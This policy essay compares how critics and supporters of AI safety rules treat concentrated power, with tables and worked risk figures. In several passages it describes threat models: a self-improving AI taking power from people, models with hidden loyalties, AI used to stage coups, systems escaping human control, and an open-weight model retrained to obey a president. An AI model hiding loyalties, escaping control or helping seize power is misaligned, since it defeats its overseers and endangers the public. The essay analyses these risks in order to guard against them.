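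Zuckerberg says that an AI engaged in self-improvement is, by definition, directing and advancing its own goals. He does not consider this harmful as long as people keep most of the power, but he has already explained how such a system could take that power away. He wants developers to watch these systems closely and "coordinate and adjust appropriately" at any sign of harm. This is close to what supporters of pacing want, and it requires the same agreement between rivals and the same ability to slow down.

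### Private power and state power

A consistent opponent of concentrated power would apply the same test to companies and governments. Meta's essay comes closer to this than Andreessen's. Zuckerberg lists government tyranny and surveillance among the dangers, and intends the private mode in Meta's agents to keep officials out as well. He also says neither he nor Meta should decide alone how people get superintelligence.

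He then proposes that frontier developers give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, along with engineers to help use them. Officials could find and repair weaknesses in important systems before the public got the finished model, without a review delaying anyone's access. He suggests the government might sometimes have a temporary advantage in using the most advanced systems.

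This could work well for security, because defenders would get a head start without a licensing board. But Zuckerberg also writes that a lead of even two months is "incredibly valuable" to a developer, and it would presumably be valuable to a government too. A state with early access could use a model to repair hospital software or to break into journalists' phones. He says his plan would not cause an imbalance of power, but he sets no limits on what officials could do with the models and gives no role to a court or legislature.

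His comparison of defenders to police works where judges, elections and a free press restrain the police. Those institutions then provide the balance, not giving citizens an AI a few months older than the government's.

Two of his promises are also in tension. He wants developers to help the police identify people who try to misuse AI, but Meta could not see what anyone asked in the private mode. Meta might still notice suspicious payments or extremely heavy use. Strong privacy is a reasonable choice for someone who fears surveillance, but it makes misuse harder to catch early.

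Zuckerberg gives Meta's independent directors power to approve the company's safety criteria and review whether each model meets them, as a check on Meta itself. This is better than leaving the decision to one person. But he calls Meta a founder-controlled company, and a founder who controls the votes can replace the directors. The check therefore depends on Zuckerberg choosing not to replace directors who disagree with him.

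### Export controls and military power

Zuckerberg also wants the United States to continue its controls on chip exports, which he says have slowed foreign developers. These controls give the government power over who may train AI, and critics of safety regulation object to this kind of power when the stated reason is safety. However, Zuckerberg opposes barring Americans from foreign open-weight models, and he defends distillation.

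Export controls can be consistent with opposition to concentrated power if the aim is to keep AI from a government that no court or election can check. An advocate who accepts this has given up the general principle that restricting access makes the world less free. The debate is then about which restrictions do more good than harm, and supporters of safety rules can make their case on the same terms. The advocate should also worry about who holds power under the controls, because people in most countries might be able to use American AI but not build their own.

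Zuckerberg wants the leading systems to "encode our values", meaning American and democratic ones. Elsewhere he objects to developers who build their own values into a model. The two positions can be consistent if the value he wants encoded is letting each user choose, but someone in another country may not see much difference between a company's values and a foreign country's.

Andreessen supports state power more openly when it serves the West. He says start-ups should not receive government assistance, yet he would use the combined full power of companies, scientists and governments to win the contest with China. He expects AI advisers to help commanders make better decisions, which would reduce deaths in war. Open source is part of this strategy for him, and the topics listed for *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism*, a 2024 Conversations with Tyler interview, include the importance of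 open source for national security.

Better information could prevent some mistakes in war. But a government that joins with its largest companies to seek global dominance is concentrating power, even if its citizens can download good models. Andreessen may think American dominance is much better than Chinese dominance, and many people would agree, but preferring one holder of concentrated power to another is different from opposing concentration.

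### A path to concentrated control, or the main path

Critics sometimes go from claiming that regulation could concentrate power to claiming that it is the most likely way for power to become concentrated. The difference is easier to see with hypothetical numbers.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a few people gain lasting control of AI if governments adopt no safety rules. A company might pull far ahead of its rivals, or a president might secretly take over the best system. Suppose also that safety rules, such as required outside audits, lower that chance by 10 percentage points but give officials powers they could abuse, which raises it by 5. Regulation would then be one of the routes to concentrated control, but the overall chance would still fall to 25%.

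| Effect of the rules | Points removed from 30% | Points added | New total | Part of the total that comes from the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They help, and are a minor route | 10 | 5 | 25% | 20% |
| They do harm, and are a minor route | 2 | 8 | 36% | 22% |
| They help, and are the main route | 20 | 12 | 22% | 55% |

The last row matters most for the critics' argument. In that row, regulation is the most likely route to concentrated control, yet repealing the rules would raise the risk from 22% to 30%. In the row above it, regulation is only a minor route, but critics would be right that the rules increase concentration. People deciding whether to adopt a rule therefore need to know how much risk it adds minus how much it removes, which they can't work out just from knowing whether regulation is the most likely route.

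Andreessen and Sacks have argued at length about the points of control that rules add, but have said little about those that rules might remove. Their case is most reasonable for rules that could remove very few, such as a licence that only checks whether a model insults people. It is much less reasonable for a rule that requires developers to let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties.

The table also leaves out every other danger. A rule that raised the risk of concentrated control by six percentage points could be worthwhile if it cut the risk of an equally bad catastrophe by ten. Critics who put the chance of catastrophe near zero will not accept that trade.

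### The more consistent critics

Howard's version is more consistent than Andreessen's or Zuckerberg's. He distrusts companies and licensing boards alike, accepts that AI might become extremely powerful, and asks developers to disclose how they build their models. Toner (2025), in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, singles him out as a critic who takes advanced AI seriously but considers centralised power a worse danger than misaligned superintelligence. His weakest assumption is that people could still recover if many copies of a very powerful system stopped obeying.

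Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, deals with that possibility more directly. In 2023 he proposed defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, as an alternative to both rapid development of everything and central control. Its supporters try to speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, and prefer those that need no central control. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the general approach a good bet.

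In January 2025 Buterin added that if legal liability proved too weak to make AI safe, he would consider an emergency cut of 90 to 99% in the world's available computing power for a year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly signatures from several international bodies to keep running. No signature could authorize some chips without authorizing all of them, so officials could not use the system to shut down a single company or political opponent.

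Buterin's proposal answers part of the fear about enforcement, because it removes the power to choose favourites. Some power would remain, since a body that can stop the world's AI can threaten to do so. The proposal would also leave the largest owners of chips ahead of everyone else, and it would fail if an important manufacturer refused to take part. But unlike most critics, Buterin has described what he would do if AI turned out not to obey.

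Fight for the Future (2026), an American digital rights group, applies the test to private power most strictly. On the day Zuckerberg's essay came out, the group agreed with him that open-source AI is vital against centralised control, but warned that the public would lose if everyone ran AI designed by Meta, even if all of it were open source. It suspects Meta of copying Google's Android strategy of winning the market with free software and then adding parts that only the company controls.

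The comparison with Android shows why publishing a model's weights does not necessarily disperse power. Anyone may copy the basic Android code, yet most phone makers outside China depend on Google's app store and services. A company could likewise publish a model's weights and still control the agents, glasses and accounts through which people use it. Fight for the Future therefore wants as much competition as possible, and support for open AI that does not depend on corporate interests. On misuse, its statement says people need capable AI to understand attacks on voting and benefit systems, but it does not discuss attacks that are hard to defend against, such as biological ones.

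| Critic | Checks on companies | Checks on governments | If AI does not obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard | Open models, disclosure and liability | No licensing board and no monitoring of ordinary computers | Unsure of the danger, and would open self-improvement to everyone |
| Buterin | Liability, and defensive technology that nobody controls | Emergency powers that cannot single anyone out | A temporary worldwide cut in computing power |
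| Fight for the Future | As much competition as possible | Its statement on Zuckerberg's essay proposes none | Its statement does not discuss this |
| Patel | Competition at every level of the industry | Laws against AI surveillance and other abuses | Rules for precautions that no company can take alone |
| Andreessen | Competition and open source | No worldwide monitoring, but partnership with the state against China | Dismisses the possibility |
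| Zuckerberg | Wide distribution, and approval by each company's board | A private mode, alongside early access for the state | Competing agents, and coordination between developers |

Andreessen and Zuckerberg warn of monopoly, but neither proposes stronger antitrust enforcement in his essay, which is a serious omission. Patel and Howard accept more public rules than the other critics do, which makes their positions easier to defend. They also show that a critic can oppose a licence without opposing transparency or limits on government use.

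### The same test for safety advocates

Many safety advocates fear that a few people will use AI to seize power, and many of them also want to keep powerful models from the public. In August 2026 Altman suggested how restricting access could lead to the outcome they fear. He said that people who are very frightened of losing control of AI may agree to trade away a lot of liberty for safety. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in* (2026) took this as a reference to Amodei. Altman's warning also applies to OpenAI, which keeps its most powerful models closed.

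Ngo (2024) made a similar criticism in more detail in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, while he worked at OpenAI. He called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its members tend to act in ways that increase its power, whatever their motives. They raise large sums, seek influence in governments and companies, prefer to hire people who share their concerns, and try to prevent the release of research and model weights. They also helped found three leading AI companies.

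Ngo did not think these actions were necessarily selfish or wrong. He argued that outsiders cannot easily tell someone who seeks power to protect the world from someone who simply wants it, so they resist anyone who appears to be gaining control. He counted the accelerationist movement for open-source AI as part of that resistance. He advised safety advocates to inform the public, build mechanisms against concentrated power, and stop assuming they must personally ensure a good outcome.

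His criticism explains the distrust well, but it does not show that any particular safety rule concentrates power. It also applies to the other side, because investors who put more than $100 million into a political group are seeking power too, and an outsider cannot read their motives either.

Toner borrows a distinction from the writer Virginia Postrel between dynamism, in which people experiment and compete, and stasis, in which authorities plan and control. She sees stasis in several of the AI safety community's habits, though she does not think AI safety requires it. One habit is to favor having fewer leading AI projects, perhaps only one, in the belief that fewer projects could coordinate more easily. Most of the plans for "victory" she has heard involve a single project building advanced AI, and put off the question of what happens next.

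The safety advocates' argument has a gap similar to Zuckerberg's. He assumes that many agents will restrain one another, and they assume that something will restrain whoever leads the single project. They need to explain what would stop one group from misusing the most powerful technology in history, just as anyone who wants to give the technology to everyone needs to explain what would stop a murderer from using it to kill.

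Toner says that people concerned with existential risk also went further than *Frontier AI Regulation* and for months treated licensing as the standard recommendation. She helped run two workshops in August 2023 on how licensing might work, and the conclusion was that it was not feasible, at least then. She prefers transparency, whistleblower protection and outside audits. She also values open models, though she would delay the release of frontier ones somewhat as a precaution.

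Toner prefers delay to permanent restriction partly for a practical reason. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she distinguishes rules about the frontier from rules about a fixed ability, such as engineering smallpox. The frontier gets more expensive to reach, so governments can watch the few developers there. But a fixed ability gets cheaper to reproduce, as Narayanan and Kapoor also stressed, and within a couple of years a model that has it may run on a gaming chip in a laptop.

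She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She is criticizing a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to track chips and secure model weights to keep dangerous models from terrorists. Wang has since become head of AI at Meta, which now argues for giving superintelligence to everyone.

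Instead of permanent restriction, Toner would use what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between when a dangerous ability first appears and when it becomes widely available. Society could use the buffer to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and strengthen power companies' computer systems. Briefly delaying open releases would lengthen it. She admits that fast progress could make the buffer too short, and the lag of a few months between closed and open models in late 2026 left little time for biological defences.

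She does not extend this argument to systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. She also suspects that many advocates of restriction mainly fear a takeover by such systems and talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable. If so, stating that fear openly would make them more convincing. Watching a handful of frontier developers for signs of lost control is much less intrusive than keeping dangerous knowledge from everybody forever.

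### Rules against concentration itself

Some safety researchers treat concentrated power as the target of regulation. In *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research group Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group could use AI to take over a country. They are most worried about AI that is loyal to one leader, AI with loyalties that others cannot detect, and exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's.

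These dangers reinforce one another. A head of state with exclusive access to AI could ask it how to stage a coup and how to place loyal AI in the army. A chief executive could use it to hide loyalties in models that the army or the government later bought. Forethought thinks the risk is greatest if one project is far ahead of its competitors or if the military uses fully autonomous AI.

Davidson and colleagues propose that developers forbid their models from helping with coups, check them for secret loyalties, and share frontier systems with several different groups. They also propose that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. These are safety rules, and some of them would restrict people, but they are meant to reduce the risk of concentrated power that the critics care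 about.

The rules have weaknesses too. Somebody has to choose which groups share the best systems, and a government could favour its friends. An auditor who works for the executive may not report the president. In *Locked Down*, Leicht warns that security measures can drift towards placing frontier AI with intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". He would divide control between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between the government and outside bodies. Under that division, the Commerce Secretary could not have withdrawn Fable 5 with a single letter.

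A rule against helping with coups also conflicts with the wish for AI that serves only its user. A model that refuses a president's illegal order is applying a limit set by someone else. Zuckerberg's "legal and safety boundaries" could include this refusal, but critics who oppose all centrally set values in AI would have to make an exception for it. Open weights make that exception hard to enforce, because a president with his own copy of a model could have it retrained to obey. A company that runs a closed model could preserve the refusal, unless its chief executive was part of the plot.
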